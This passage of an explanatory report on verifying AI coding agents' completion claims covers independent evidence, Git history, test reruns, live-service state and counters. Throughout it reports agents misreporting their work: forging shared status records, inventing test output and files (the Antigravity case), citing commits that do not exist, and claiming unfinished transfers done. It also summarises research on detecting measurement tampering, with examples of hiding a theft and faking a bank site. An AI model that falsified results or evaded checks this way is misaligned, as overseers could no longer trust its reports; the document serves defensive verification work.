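A second check seems sensible if the first leaves some doubt. If both have the error rates above, the agent cannot influence either, and their errors are independent, then both passing would raise the probability to 99.9%.

Suppose the company's dashboard and its nightly email both take the number of copied customers from a status table that the agent can edit, so a single edit changes both. If the agent makes that edit in half of its failures, both checks pass each time, however carefully the company designed them. The second check raises the probability that the agent's claim is true only from 84.5% to 84.8%, because it catches a few ordinary errors and none of the forgeries.

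Adding more checks of the same table eventually makes verification less reliable, because each extra check wrongly rejects some completed tasks while forged completions still pass. If the company required ten such checks to pass, the probability would be 82.7%. The PCAOB similarly warns auditors that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality.

A second record from a source the agent cannot write to is far more useful. Added to the single compromised check, it would raise the probability from 84.5% to 99.1%. To determine whether two records are independent, someone has to trace each one to where its data originated and check whether one action by the agent could change both.

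Records can also share a fault that has nothing to do with the agent. Two scripts might read the same out-of-date copy of the database and give the same wrong result. They would be independent of the agent but not of each other, so the company would again be counting one piece of evidence twice.

### Detecting measurements that an agent altered together

An agent might also alter several separate records until they all agree. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether a language model could help detect this.

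In one example, two cameras watch a diamond. If an AI system hacks only one camera, the two pictures will disagree, and someone will know that something is wrong. If it hacks both convincingly, nothing will look unusual. A detector might learn what tampering looks like from the failed attempts and then recognise the successful ones.

The team built four datasets. Each example contains a text and several yes-or-no measurements of an outcome. In a "trusted" group of easy examples, the measurements always match the truth. In a larger "untrusted" group they may not, and the detector is trained without the true answers. When every measurement indicates success, the example is a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if it did not.

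| Dataset | Outcome to detect | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program leaves the diamond in place | The highest shine, the highest hardness and the printed contents of the vault | Four methods beat the simple ones |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story makes its profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | The best method beat the simple ones but was far from perfect |
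| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three features of a rewritten version | The best method beat the simple ones but fell short of a detector trained on the true answers |
| Function correctness | A piece of code is correct | Its test results | No method beat the simple ones |

In one fake positive from the vault dataset, the program removes the diamond and leaves a rock of the same hardness. It also changes the function that reports shine and the one that prints the contents, so all three measurements still indicate a diamond. In one of the stories, the AI plans a deception like Wirecard's. It intends to build a fake bank website, use a fraudulent email to send the auditor there, and answer the auditor's calls with synthetic voices.

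In the most successful method overall, the researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to separate trusted examples from those in which the measurements disagreed. Finally, they applied the probe to examples in which every measurement indicated success.

The probe separated real positives from fake ones with an AUROC of 0.93 on the vault dataset. A second probe, which looked for examples unlike the trusted ones, scored 0.91. The researchers also set a threshold, without using the true answers, that was meant to let through 5% of the fake positives. The two probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%. The paper is inconsistent about how good these results are. According to one passage, no method came close to a probe trained on the true answers, but a summary table lists four that did.

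The failure on code is more relevant to coding agents. When some tests pass and others fail, the cause is usually an ordinary bug, so disagreement between tests is poor evidence of tampering. Similarly, in the customer-records example, if the row count is correct but the phone numbers don't match, the agent might have added filler rows, or the copy command might have mishandled a field.

The probe stopped working on a variant of the stories that stated whether the auditor's findings would look suspicious. It had apparently learned to predict whether the auditor would notice tampering instead of whether any had occurred. Some versions that retrained the whole model on this variant scored between 0.9 and 0.95, so the information needed to detect tampering was available.

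These results come from artificial examples and from models with at most 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. No agent was trying to evade the detector, and Roger and colleagues recommended testing it against agents with an incentive to do so. The approach also needs several measurements of the same outcome, which may not exist for work such as research, where the value of a result can take years to become clear.

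Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) later tested a related approach in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, using models' internal features to flag cases that differed substantially from those in training. Their detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. They concluded that such detectors might be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and better ways of evaluating them.

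A company can apply the two-camera idea without reading a model's internal activity by collecting measurements from separate sources. It can then investigate when they disagree, as the PCAOB requires of auditors whose evidence conflicts. In the customer-records example, it might compare the new table with both a saved copy of the old one and the sales department's list. An agent that had altered the saved copy would also have to alter the list to hide the change, and a mistake in either would give someone a reason to investigate.

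## Version control and test runs as evidence

The agent in the example also reports that it committed a code fix and that all tests pass. The evidence for both claims is in a code repository that the agent can write to, so that evidence is less independent than the sales department's customer list. But Git, the program most developers use to track code versions, stores history in a way that makes some alterations easy to detect.

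### How Git identifies content

Git stores each version of a file under a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's content. To calculate it, Git adds a header with the content's type and length, then runs the header and content through a hash function called SHA-1, which returns 40 characters. The same text gets the same hash on any computer. In an example from Git's official book, changing a file's text from "version 1" to "version 2" changes the start of its hash from 83baae to 1f7a7a.

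A folder becomes a "tree", which lists the name and hash of each file and subfolder. A commit contains the hash of the top-level tree, the hash of the commit before it (its parent), the names of the author and committer, two dates and a message. Git hashes trees and commits in the same way as files. Leaving out the headers and writing H for the hash function:

- file hash = H(content)
- tree hash = H(names and hashes of the files and subfolders)
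- commit hash = H(tree hash, parent hash, names, dates, message)

If somebody changes one character of a file in an old commit, the file's hash changes, which changes the tree's hash and then the commit's. Each later commit contains the hash of the one before it, so all the later hashes change too. A company that has written down a single commit hash can therefore check every file in that commit and all the history before it.

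This guarantee depends on the strength of the hash function. In 2017 researchers at Google and CWI Amsterdam produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Current versions of Git detect that kind of attack, and Git can also use SHA-256, a stronger function. Making a new file match an already recorded hash is much harder than creating two files with the same hash.

### What a commit proves

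A commit hash fixes the exact content of the files and the chain of earlier commits. It also fixes the order of the commits, because nobody can include a parent's hash in a commit before the parent exists.

The names and dates in a commit are much weaker evidence, because Git takes them from settings that the writer controls. Git's *Environment Variables* lists some of these settings, including GIT_AUTHOR_NAME and GIT_COMMITTER_DATE. An agent could make a commit tonight under a colleague's name and date it last Tuesday. The hash would then make that date hard to alter, even though it is false.

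A server's clock can narrow down when a commit was really made. Suppose a colleague's commit reaches the company's server at 1:30 and the agent's commit, which has the colleague's as its parent, arrives at 2:10. If the agent could only have got the parent from the server, it made its commit between those times, whatever date the commit contains. A cryptographic signature on the commit would help identify who made it, but only if the agent and the developer use different keys.

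Nothing in a commit shows that the code works, since Git hashes a broken fix in the same way as a good one.

### Branches and the local repository

Developers usually refer to a branch, such as "main", instead of a hash. Git's book describes a branch as a pointer, which in the basic case is a small file containing the hash of a commit. Each new commit on the branch moves the pointer forward, but a single command can point it at any other commit. If an agent moves "main" back by one commit, the latest commit disappears from the branch's history, although Git may keep the data for some time. The claim "The fix is on main" can therefore become false after it is made, so a verifier should record the hash as well as the branch name.

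An agent's local repository also contains a reference such as "origin/main", which records where the branch on the company's server was when the local copy last communicated with the server. An agent that can write to the repository's files can change this record. If Git reports that the local branch is up to date with "origin/main", that does not prove the agent pushed anything.

Git also keeps a local list, called the reflog, of where each branch has pointed. It helps find a commit that somebody made and then undid, but whoever runs Git can choose the descriptions in the list and remove its entries.

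Ordinary Git commands can mislead a person who runs them in the agent's environment. The GIT_EXTERNAL_DIFF variable makes `git diff` run another program to show what changed, and that program can print anything. A verifier can avoid this problem by using a separate computer.

### A remote copy with protected branches

Most teams share code by sending, or pushing, commits to a remote repository on a server such as GitHub. A force push can replace a branch's existing history instead of adding to it. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that protection rules determine whether people can force-push to a branch or delete it, and can require checks to pass before a change is added to the branch.

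The table applies when the agent has permission to push to the remote but is not an administrator, and the company keeps the independent copy under a separate account.

| What the agent might do | Local repository | Remote with a protected branch | Independent copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a file without changing the commit's hash | No | No | No |
| Put a false name or date in a new commit | Yes | Yes | The copy would include it |
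| Move a branch backwards or delete it | Yes | Only if the rules allow it | No |
| Erase the list of earlier branch positions | Yes | No | No |

The independent copy has to keep old branch positions. If it simply mirrors the remote, it will copy a deletion as well.

A "protected" branch is not guaranteed much protection, because the rules vary. GitHub's *Expanded branch protection rules* (2019) introduced settings that let everyone with push access force-push to a protected branch or delete it. Repository administrators choose these settings, so an agent with an administrator's credentials could turn the protection off. The company should read the branch's rules and check who can change them.

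A merge rule can be switched on and still have no checks to enforce. *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an agent that wrote tests and configured a continuous integration service, which runs tests automatically when code changes. The agent then merged its pull requests before any of the checks had started. The rule allowed the merges because nothing was blocking them yet, and some of the tests later failed on code already in the main branch. A rule that named its required checks would have held each merge until those checks had reported a result.

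GitHub also keeps its own activity record of pushes, force pushes and branch changes, with the account that made each one. This record is better evidence of who pushed a commit than the author field, because it depends on the credentials the server accepted. But if the agent uses a developer's account, the record shows the developer's name.

### Checking the reported fix

In the example, suppose the company recorded the latest commit on the main branch before the agent started. Call its hash START, and call the hash in the agent's report CLAIMED. On a computer the agent has never used, someone can run four commands:

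```
git clone "$REPO" check && cd check
git merge-base --is-ancestor "$CLAIMED" origin/main
git merge-base --is-ancestor "$START" "$CLAIMED"
git diff --stat "$START" "$CLAIMED"
```

The first command downloads a fresh copy from the remote, so "origin/main" is current. The second succeeds only if the claimed commit is in the main branch's history on the server. The third succeeds only if the agent added to the old history rather than replacing it. The fourth lists every file that differs between the two commits.

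The second and third commands print nothing when they work. They give an exit code, a number a program returns when it ends, where 0 means success.

A commit that an agent reports may be missing. Explyt, a company that sells its own coding agent, collected public complaints about several others. In one, a version of Codex that reviews code on GitHub reported committing a change and opening a pull request, but the user found that the hashes it cited were not on any branch. In another, Codex committed its work correctly and then listed the same files as uncommitted. These are single users' reports, and Explyt did not estimate how common such errors are.

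The check can also raise a false alarm. Some teams combine all the commits in a pull request into one when they merge it, which creates a new hash. The reported commit would then be missing from the main branch even though the fix was there, and the company would have to compare the files instead.

The list of changed files should match the agent's report item by item. Explyt gives the example of an agent that writes three of five files because a permissions rule blocks the other two, then reports that it updated "the files". Unexpected files matter just as much. If the agent reported a small change to phone number formatting but the list includes a test file, someone should find out why. Comparing START with CLAIMED is safer than looking only at the last commit, because the agent may have made several.

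### Running the tests again

Tests that pass in an agent's working folder can fail for everyone else, because the folder may contain uncommitted files, packages the agent installed, or results from an earlier build. Explyt points out that the build programs Gradle and Maven can report success from saved results without rerunning anything. The company should therefore test the claimed commit without using saved results, in a clean checkout, which is a new folder containing only what is in the repository. A failure there might only mean that the computer running the tests lacks required software, so someone should read the error before blaming the fix.

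The tests need protection from the agent. One approach is to take the program from CLAIMED and the whole test folder from START. The company must also remove any files the agent added to the test folder, because some test programs automatically load settings from it. Pytest, which tests Python code, automatically loads settings from any file there called conftest.py. The company can run the agent's new tests afterwards, as a separate check. It might also keep some tests in a repository the agent cannot read, since agents sometimes look through a project for answers.

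The workflow definition, a file that lists the commands the continuous integration service runs, is easier to tamper with. On GitHub it normally sits in the same repository as the code. An agent that can edit it could remove the test command, and the service would still show a green tick. The company could store the definition in a repository the agent cannot write to, or require a person to approve any change to it. GitHub's *Managing protected branches* describes a rule that requires a set number of approving reviews before a merge.

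The company can check that the fix had an effect by running a test for the bug on both commits. The test should fail on START and pass on CLAIMED, which is how SWE-bench Verified checks a solution. If it passes on both, the bug was already gone or the test does not detect it.

When agents write the tests, the pass condition has to cover the tests as well. Microsoft (2026) compared coding agents on 152 test-writing tasks. An agent succeeded only if the code built, all tests passed, and it had added at least one test and removed none. The rule against removing tests kept agents from succeeding by deleting a failing test, but an agent could still add a test that checks nothing or rewrite an old one so that it always passes. A large number of tests doesn't guarantee much either. Meiklejohn's project had 154, and none of them covered the core of what the site did.

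A test usually runs in the same process as the code it tests, so the code could end the process early with exit code 0. The verifier should therefore check that every expected test appears by name in the results. Code written to deceive could forge these results too. A safer test would run the program in its own process, send it requests and compare its replies with the correct answers.

### Linking a program to its source

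A commit hash does not identify the program that users run, so an agent could commit a correct fix and then release a program built from an older version of the code.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a public specification for securing how software is built, uses provenance, which is a statement about how a program was built. Provenance identifies the finished program by its hash and records the service that built it, the instructions the service followed and, normally, the source commit.

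The specification has several levels for builds. At Level 1, the provenance exists but may be unsigned, so it is easy to forge. At Level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it. Level 3 requires the service to isolate builds from each other and to keep the signing key out of reach of user-defined build steps.

That last requirement matters because build steps run repository code that the agent may have written. If a step could read the signing key, the agent could build a program from one commit and sign a statement that it came from another. At Level 3 the service fills in the important details and signs them itself, so the agent's code cannot produce a false statement with a valid signature unless it breaks the service's isolation.

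A verifier still has to compare the provenance with what the company expected. If the agent changed the build instructions to skip the tests, the provenance would accurately identify those instructions and have a valid signature, even though the tests had not run. A build script can also download code from elsewhere, so a correct source commit does not guarantee that everything in the program came from that commit.

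### The Antigravity files that did not exist

*Antigravity bug* (2026), a user report filed in May, describes a session in Google's coding environment Antigravity, running the model Gemini 3 Flash. The screen showed proposed changes to seven files, including two new ones of 120 and 43 lines. The user clicked "Accept all", and the agent reported that it had implemented and verified the feature, including output from three passing tests in its report.

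The user searched the whole computer and found neither of the new files. The main repository and a second repository inside it had no matching commits, and there was no sign in the reflogs that anyone had made the changes and undone them. The report's summary lists zero real changes, but a later passage describes one edit to an existing file as partly real.

When the user asked what had happened, the agent said it had invented the test output because the test files were not on the disk. That explanation is plausible, but it comes from the model that had just misreported its work. The agent also said it could not tell why its commands had seemed to succeed. The harness's record of tool results would be better evidence of whether the test command ran.

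Checking the disk for the two files after clicking "Accept all" would have caught this failure, and so would running `git status`, which lists new and changed files. A check before the click would have been inconclusive, because even a working version of Antigravity might not have written the files yet. If completion had required a commit on the remote containing both files, that check would have failed at the first step.

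The same user had another problem that week, which checking that a file exists would not have caught. The agent reported writing six items, and all six existed, but someone had to open them to discover that three were skeletons with every required property empty.

### The test run with no tests

CMake is a set of tools for building and testing software, and its CTest program runs the tests. In April 2026, a user of Microsoft's CMake extension for the VS Code editor reported that Copilot had said all tests passed when it had not run any (issue #4915, quoted by Explyt).

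The agent had asked for a test by a name that matched no tests, so CTest ran zero tests and returned exit code 0, which it also returns when every test passes. The extension's maintainer explained that "the tool reports success and the agent can't tell the difference." The maintainers fixed the tool.

According to CMake's *ctest(1)*, CTest always logs an error message when it finds no tests, but by default it returns an error code only in script mode. The option `--no-tests=error` makes it return an error code in other modes too, which would have caught this failure.

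A test run can pass with only one test when there should have been 200. To catch this, the verifier needs a list of expected tests, fixed before the work starts, and has to find a passing result for each. CTest can list the tests it would run without running them, and can write its results to a file for comparison. The comparison is still needed if CTest is given the list of names to run, because it ignores any line that does not exactly match a test and would silently skip a test whose name was misspelled.

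Other options can weaken a result without reducing the number of tests. The option `--repeat until-pass:5` gives each test up to five attempts and accepts the first pass. A test that fails half the time, independently on each run, would then pass about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5^5). The company should therefore set the whole test command, including its options, in advance.

### The 474 deleted files

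*What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files* is a first-hand account of a cleanup that passed every check but was still incomplete. An agent collected the bookmarks from a folder of personal notes into one spreadsheet and deleted 474 of the notes. The owner counted the deletions in the commit itself, confirmed that four notes the agent had meant to keep were still there, and compared about eight rows of the spreadsheet with the original notes.

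The spreadsheet had 723 rows because the agent's conversion had taken only the first link from each note. That night, a separately written program found another 196 links in 90 of the notes, for a total of 919. Git still had the deleted files, so the owner could recover the missing links.

The commit accurately recorded which files the agent had deleted, but not whether their contents had survived elsewhere. Checking more rows would not have helped either, because every row was correct and a missing link has no row.

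Sampling from the notes would have worked better. If each of the 723 rows came from a different note, 90 notes had missing links, and a random sample of eight notes would have had about a two-thirds chance of including at least one of them. The owner would also have had to look for every link in each sampled note, not just confirm that the note had a row.

A complete comparison would certainly have caught the failure. The parent of the deletion commit still contains every original note, so a program can list all the links in that version and check that each has a row in the new spreadsheet. The program has to find the links without reusing the agent's conversion code, because otherwise it would take only the first link from each note and report a perfect match.

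The owner later built a small exercise with five invented notes to show why counts are not enough. Two of the notes contain the same link, so if the conversion loses one of them, the number of different links stays the same. In another faulty output, one link is wrong but all the counts are correct. The exercise catches both errors by comparing each note-link pair with a list written in advance.

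Two of the invented notes also contain useful instructions, such as which entrance to use when it rains. A comparison of links would not cover these instructions. Before the agent deletes anything, someone has to decide which text to keep and add it to the completion condition.

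## Reading the state of a live service before accepting a claim

A repository keeps its old versions, so a company can check an agent's commit days later, but a running service usually shows only its current state, which may still be changing when the agent reports. In the example, the agent also had to release the code fix by asking a deployment service to put the new version on every server. If the agent reports "released" as soon as the deployment service accepts the request, the new version might not be on every server until five minutes later, or might never reach them all.

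### Why an accepted request is not a finished operation

Many services work asynchronously, replying to a request at once and doing the work later. The HTTP standard, which sets the rules for web requests, provides status code 202 ("Accepted") for this case. The code means that the server has taken the request but has not finished processing it, and the standard calls this reply "intentionally noncommittal". The server may still refuse to act on the request, and HTTP has no way to send a second status code to report the refusal. The reply should point to a status monitor, which the agent then has to consult. Google's *Long-running operations*, a design guide for programming interfaces, similarly recommends that slow methods return a token for tracking the work instead of the final result.

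Some readers may not see finished work right away, because large services keep several copies of their data on different machines and an update takes time to reach them all. All Things Distributed's *Eventually Consistent* (2008), an article about the storage systems behind Amazon's cloud, calls this delay the inconsistency window. It lasts from the update until every reader is certain to see the new value. An eventually consistent service guarantees only that all reads will eventually return the latest value if no one makes further updates.

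Suppose a service keeps N copies of its data, treats an update as complete once W copies have confirmed it, and consults R copies for each read. If W + R > N, every read includes at least one updated copy. With three copies, W = 2 and R = 2 are enough. With W = 1 and R = 1, two copies may still be old immediately after the update, and a read from a randomly chosen copy would then miss the update two times in three.

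Some services guarantee that whoever made an update will always see it, even while other readers get the old value. An agent using such a service could check its work, find the new value and report success before anyone else can see the change. A verifier that read a copy without the update a second later would reject the same work.

Deletions are especially easy to misread. Amazon EC2 rents out virtual machines, and according to AWS's *Eventual consistency in the Amazon EC2 API*, a machine could still be running after a user tells EC2 to terminate it and gets a "not found" error. An agent that had to shut down its 8 machines after the computing job might take that error as proof that they were gone, while the company went on paying for them. AWS advises users to read the state repeatedly, waiting a couple of seconds between reads at first and eventually a few minutes.

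### Completion contracts

In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Michał Orzechowski, Renata Słota and Jacek Kitowski propose a completion contract that settles, before the work starts, what counts as done. The contract has five parts, shown here for the release of the code fix.

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Condition | All four servers report the hash of the corrected commit |
| Start | 22:00 |
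| Deadline | 22:10 |
| Responsible party | The agent |
| Recovery rule | Call the agent again if it never made a valid request; wait if it did |

A person or a program fills in the contract from a template before the agent receives the task, so the agent does not write the condition it has to meet. The verifier is an ordinary program that reads the service at fixed intervals until the deadline. It cannot change the service, and the agent never sees its readings.

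The verifier returns one of three verdicts:

- **Fulfilled:** a reading taken by the deadline met the condition.
- **Violated:** the verifier could read the service, but no reading met the condition in time.
- **Not determined:** the verifier did not get enough usable readings to decide.

These names come from WS-Agreement, a 2007 standard for agreements between service providers and their customers. According to WSAG4J's *WS-Agreement State Model*, every guarantee is "not determined" until someone can assess it. Service agreements usually bind the provider, for example to keep a website available, but a completion contract can bind the customer's agent. The completion contract's verdict is also final, whereas a guarantee in WS-Agreement is fulfilled or violated at a given moment. If the new version reached the last server at 22:12, the verdict would still be "violated", even though the release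 had worked.

Since one good reading is enough for "fulfilled", a server that started the new version and crashed a minute later could pass. A company could guard against this by requiring several good readings in a row.

"Not determined" needs a narrow definition, or failures will be recorded under it. *Bounded Loops* (2026) allows the equivalent verdict only if someone called the check incorrectly or the check cannot read certain files that do not belong to the agent. Empty or malformed output from the agent counts as a rejection. Under this rule, an empty customer table would violate the contract, while a database that did not respond would leave the verdict undetermined.

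### An experiment on a live data service

The researchers tested their contracts on Onedata, which presents independently run storage sites as a single service. Changes take time to travel between its sites even when every component is healthy. Agents built on seven models attempted two tasks:

- **Placement:** copy a small file to a named site and confirm that it arrived. The condition was that the file's size at that site, in bytes, matched the expected size.
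- **Deletion:** remove a file from every site. The condition was that the file's path no longer existed and no site still held any of its bytes.

Both tasks had a 30-second deadline, and the verifier read the service every 3 seconds. Each model attempted each task eight times, for 56 trials per task. The team also ran 56 placement trials in which it delayed transfers to the target site by 35 seconds, so that no file could arrive in time.

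Without the delay, 33 of the 56 placements and 40 of the 56 deletions met their conditions by the deadline. The researchers then worked out which trials four simpler methods would have accepted. The first accepted the agent's report. The second monitored the agent's calls and the service's health, and accepted the work unless an error appeared. The third used a model judge to read the transcript, and the fourth read the service's state once, when the agent reported.

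| Method | Failed placements accepted (of 23) | Successful placements not accepted (of 33) | Delayed placements accepted (of 56) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's report | 21 | 9 | 37 | 12 |
| Calls and service health | 14 | 1 | 47 | 11 |
| Model judge | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Single reading | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Repeated reading until the deadline is not in the table because its results were used as the correct answers. It has no errors by definition, so the experiment cannot show how it would compare with a more thorough check.

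Health monitoring did worst when transfers were slow, since a slow transfer raises no alarm. The judge accepted almost no failures, but it also accepted none of the 40 successful deletions, so a company relying on it would have had to recheck them all.

A single reading worked well for placements but wrongly accepted more than half of the failed deletions. Most failed placements never left anything at the target site, so the timing of the reading hardly mattered. But a deleted file's path may disappear while some of its bytes remain, so a reading taken too early could wrongly show that the deletion succeeded.

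### What the agents had read before reporting falsely

In 20 of the 21 false placement reports, the agent had read something from the service before claiming success.

| What the agent did | False reports | What its reading showed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the reading | 6 | Nothing at the target site |
| Checked the job, not the data | 5 | The service had accepted the transfer job, but the target still held zero bytes |
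| Reported a late arrival | 5 | The file did arrive, but after the deadline |
| Read the wrong number | 4 | The total size of the folder, which the agent took for the size of the file |
| Did not check | 1 | No reading |

The five agents that checked only the job treated an accepted request as a completed one, which is an easy mistake when a service returns status code 202. The five late arrivals are less serious because those reports eventually became true. Elsewhere, the paper contradicts this count and lists only four late arrivals among all 23 failed placements. With either count, at least 16 of the 21 reports never became true.

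In a separate comparison, the researchers tested whether showing the agent its contract helps. They added the exact target, the condition and the deadline to the prompt, and told the agent to keep checking until the file arrived or time ran out. Failures fell from 23 to 8 out of 56, and no agent chose the wrong site. But the agents still reported six of the eight failures as complete. Sharing the condition with the agent seems worthwhile, but the company still has to check whether it was met.

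### Choosing the deadline

The number of successes depends heavily on the deadline. The researchers recalculated the verdicts for the 56 ordinary placements with deadlines from 10 to 40 seconds, which gives these totals:

| Deadline | Successful placements (of 56) |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0 |
| 20 seconds | 15 |
| 25 seconds | 24 |
| 30 seconds | 33 |
| 35 seconds | 35 |
| 40 seconds | 36 |

A 10-second deadline would have rejected every placement, including those where the agent had done everything right. Extending the deadline from 30 to 40 seconds would have added only three successes. In 19 of the remaining trials, the file never arrived because the agent had not requested a transfer or had requested the wrong one.

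A company could choose its deadline in the same way, by timing tasks it knows to be correct and allowing somewhat longer than most of them take. The clock in this experiment started before the agent did, so the deadline had to cover the agent's work as well as the transfer.

### Holding back the report until the verdict

In further trials, the researchers added a gate that withheld the agent's completion report until the verdict was "fulfilled". After a "violated" verdict, the system looked for the cause. If the agent had not made a valid request in time, the system called the agent again with the correct target. If the request was valid but the service was slow, the system waited and read the state again. If the evidence pointed to both causes, it took both steps, and if the evidence was insufficient, it made one more check. The system allowed at most three rounds and about two minutes.

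For example, some models gave the target site's display name where the service required an internal identifier. The service accepted the request and its health indicators stayed green, but no file moved. The system called the agent again with the right identifier and released the report only after the file had arrived.

The gate admitted 109 of 112 placement trials, half of which had the artificial delay, and ended the other three as unverified. Later readings contradicted none of the 109, though the true contradiction rate could still be as high as 3.4%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The gate also admitted all 50 deletion trials, again with no later contradictions.

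Only 27 of the 109 admitted placements succeeded on the first attempt and the other 82 needed recovery, so these results do not mean that the agents met their deadlines. The first verdict stays on record, so a company can still see which tasks were late. The later readings tested the same condition as the gate, so they would have revealed a file that disappeared, but not one with the wrong contents.

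Diagnosing the cause of each failure made recovery more effective. The system completed all 56 ordinary placements, while waiting after every failure would have completed at most 40, because waiting cannot produce a transfer that nobody requested. However, the system's diagnoses were less reliable than its verdicts. In failures without the artificial delay, they matched a researcher's judgment in only 28 of 39 cases. A wrong diagnosis could slow recovery, but it could not make the system accept an unfinished task, because the condition still had to hold.

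The gate raised spending on model use by 5% to 17% for the two models whose bills the researchers could compare. Eight ordinary placements with Claude Sonnet 5 cost $1.84 with the gate and $1.57 without it. With only eight trials in each comparison, these percentages are rough. The verifier itself used only about a third of one processor core to monitor 100 contracts at once.

### What the condition left out

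The placement condition compared only the number of bytes, so a corrupted file of the right length would have passed. Comparing content hashes would catch this if the service provided them. A contract also guarantees nothing about side effects unless its condition mentions them.

The contracts came from two templates, one for each task. In a small test, a model derived the correct contract from all 112 written goals, but those goals followed templates too. A request such as "move our customers to the new system" would be much harder to turn into a condition.

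The researchers assumed that agents make mistakes, but did not consider agents that deliberately try to evade the check. Each agent had five tools, only one of which could change anything. An agent with wider permissions might create a filler file of the expected length. The agents made 117 calls to tools outside the permitted set, all of which the system blocked. Of these, 64 were to an operation that offered another way to place files. These attempts were not necessarily dishonest, but a company that gives its agent more tools cannot assume that the agent will use only the expected ones.

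The experiment also covered only one service and one kind of artificial fault, and none of the seven models is among the most capable available now. The rates of false reports may therefore be quite different elsewhere. The argument for reading the service's state does not depend on those rates, though a company with a very reliable agent would gain less from doing so.

### A snapshot before the work

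A "fulfilled" verdict does not show that the agent did the work, because the corrected version might already have been on all four servers at 22:00. To rule this out, the verifier needs a snapshot, a reading of the same state taken before the agent starts.

| Condition before | Condition after | What the company can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Not met | Met | The state changed during the task |
| Met | Met | There is no evidence that the agent did anything |
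| Not met | Not met | The task is not done |
| Met | Not met | Something undid a state that already held |

Even in the first case, someone else may have made the change. The deployment service's own log could show whose credentials made the request.

A delayed request can also make the snapshot misleading. Suppose an agent requests a release, gets a timeout and stops, and the company starts a second agent while the first request is still queued. The snapshot would show the old version, and when the queued request took effect, the second agent would seem to have done the work. The company should therefore wait for the state to settle before taking the snapshot. The deletion trials with the gate followed this rule, and the researchers excluded six of the 56 planned trials because two sites did not yet hold settled copies of the file. They also recorded each file's internal identifier in advance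 so that the verifier could search for leftover bytes after the path had disappeared.

In *Task-State Governance*, Yang and colleagues call the missing snapshot the "no-op loophole" (a no-op is an operation that changes nothing). In their benchmark, agents without contracts often stopped before a web application had saved their updates. But agents with contracts got 21 of 36 tasks fully correct, compared with 18 for agents that acted directly on the screen, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Using contracts also took about 2.2 times as long.

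### Gates that read other evidence

*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes an earlier gate. A worker agent submits a structured claim with supporting evidence, and a verifier that cannot change the work decides whether to admit it. The claim must meet eleven conditions, including a named owner, sufficient evidence and no unresolved problems. If any condition is in doubt, the gate fails closed and withholds the claim.

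This gate reads a file of evidence that the agents helped to assemble, whereas the data-service verifier reads the service directly. An agent that mistook a folder's size for a file's size could record the wrong number, and the gate might have nothing to compare it with. The design also sets no deadline for the state to appear.

Nguyen and Tran report that 1,791 of 1,800 verification events (99.5%) ended in success, but they warn that this is not a task completion rate. Only 17 events came from production, and the gate blocked eight of those. The rest were synthetic or otherwise from outside production, and 1,762 of the 1,800 came from a single source. Nobody independently checked whether the blocked claims were wrong or compared the system with and without the gate. The paper is therefore better evidence that such a gate can be built and audited than that it catches false claims.

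*StateAct* (2026) describes a gate for agents that operate a computer's screen and files. When the agent tries to finish, a separate checker receives only the original instruction and read-only access to the machine. It does not see the agent's messages or reasons for stopping, so a confident report cannot influence it. The checker must find the file or database named in the task, and it rejects evidence found only in a side file the agent created.

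Nobody has to write a condition for this gate, so it is easier to use on varied tasks than a completion contract. But the checker receives no expected values and must infer the correct result from the instruction, so it could misunderstand the task just as the agent did. After a rejection, the agent tries to fix a named gap, for up to three rounds. Naming the gap helps an agent that made an honest mistake, but it also shows an agent looking for a shortcut what the checker checks for.

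## Counters, usage meters and bills as evidence

The state of a service shows a task's result, but some claims are about quantities. In the example, the agent reported copying 10,000 records and running 8 machines for 6 hours. Databases and monitoring programs count such things as they happen, and cloud providers measure them for billing.

### The difference between two readings

A counter is a number that a program raises each time something happens, such as a database inserting a row. A monotonic counter never goes down. *Metric types*, part of the documentation for the monitoring program Prometheus, allows one exception, a return to zero when the program that keeps the counter restarts. In Prometheus, a number that can also fall, such as the amount of memory in use, is called a gauge.

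The number of rows in a table is a gauge, because people can delete rows. A new table with 9,400 rows may have gained exactly that many, or gained 10,000 and lost 600. A counter of insertions would help distinguish these cases.

One reading of a counter is of little use, because it includes everything since the last restart. A verifier has to read it before and after the job and subtract. The difference is

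D = U + R + O − L,

where U is the number of different customer records the agent inserted, R is the number it inserted again by mistake, O is the number of rows other people or programs inserted, and L is the number of events that the counter missed or a reset erased.

Suppose the counter stood at 250,000 before the job, and the agent copied 9,400 different records.

| What else happened | Reading after the job | Difference |
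|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 259,400 | 9,400 |
| A retry copied 600 records a second time | 260,000 | 10,000 |
| Another program inserted 600 rows | 260,000 | 10,000 |
| The database restarted after 5,000 copies | 4,400 | −245,600 |

The negative difference makes the restart obvious. But if the counter had started at 1,000, the difference would have been 3,400, which looks like a real result. To prevent this confusion, OpenTelemetry's *Metrics Data Model*, a standard for monitoring data, strongly recommends that each reading include the time the count began. If that time changes between two readings, the counter has restarted.

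OpenTelemetry also requires each counter to have only one writer. If two copies of a program report under the same name, one at 250,000 and the other at 4,000, their readings will look like a series of resets. Some systems report the change since the last reading instead of a running total. If one of those reports is lost, its events are missing from the count, whereas a running total would include them in the next reading.

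If the verifier can rule out missed events and resets, L is zero and U is at most D. The verifier can then reject a claim of 10,000 insertions if the difference is only 9,400, even without knowing who else was using the database. A difference of 10,000 would not confirm the claim, because repeats and other programs could account for 600 of the insertions.

### Comparing records by key

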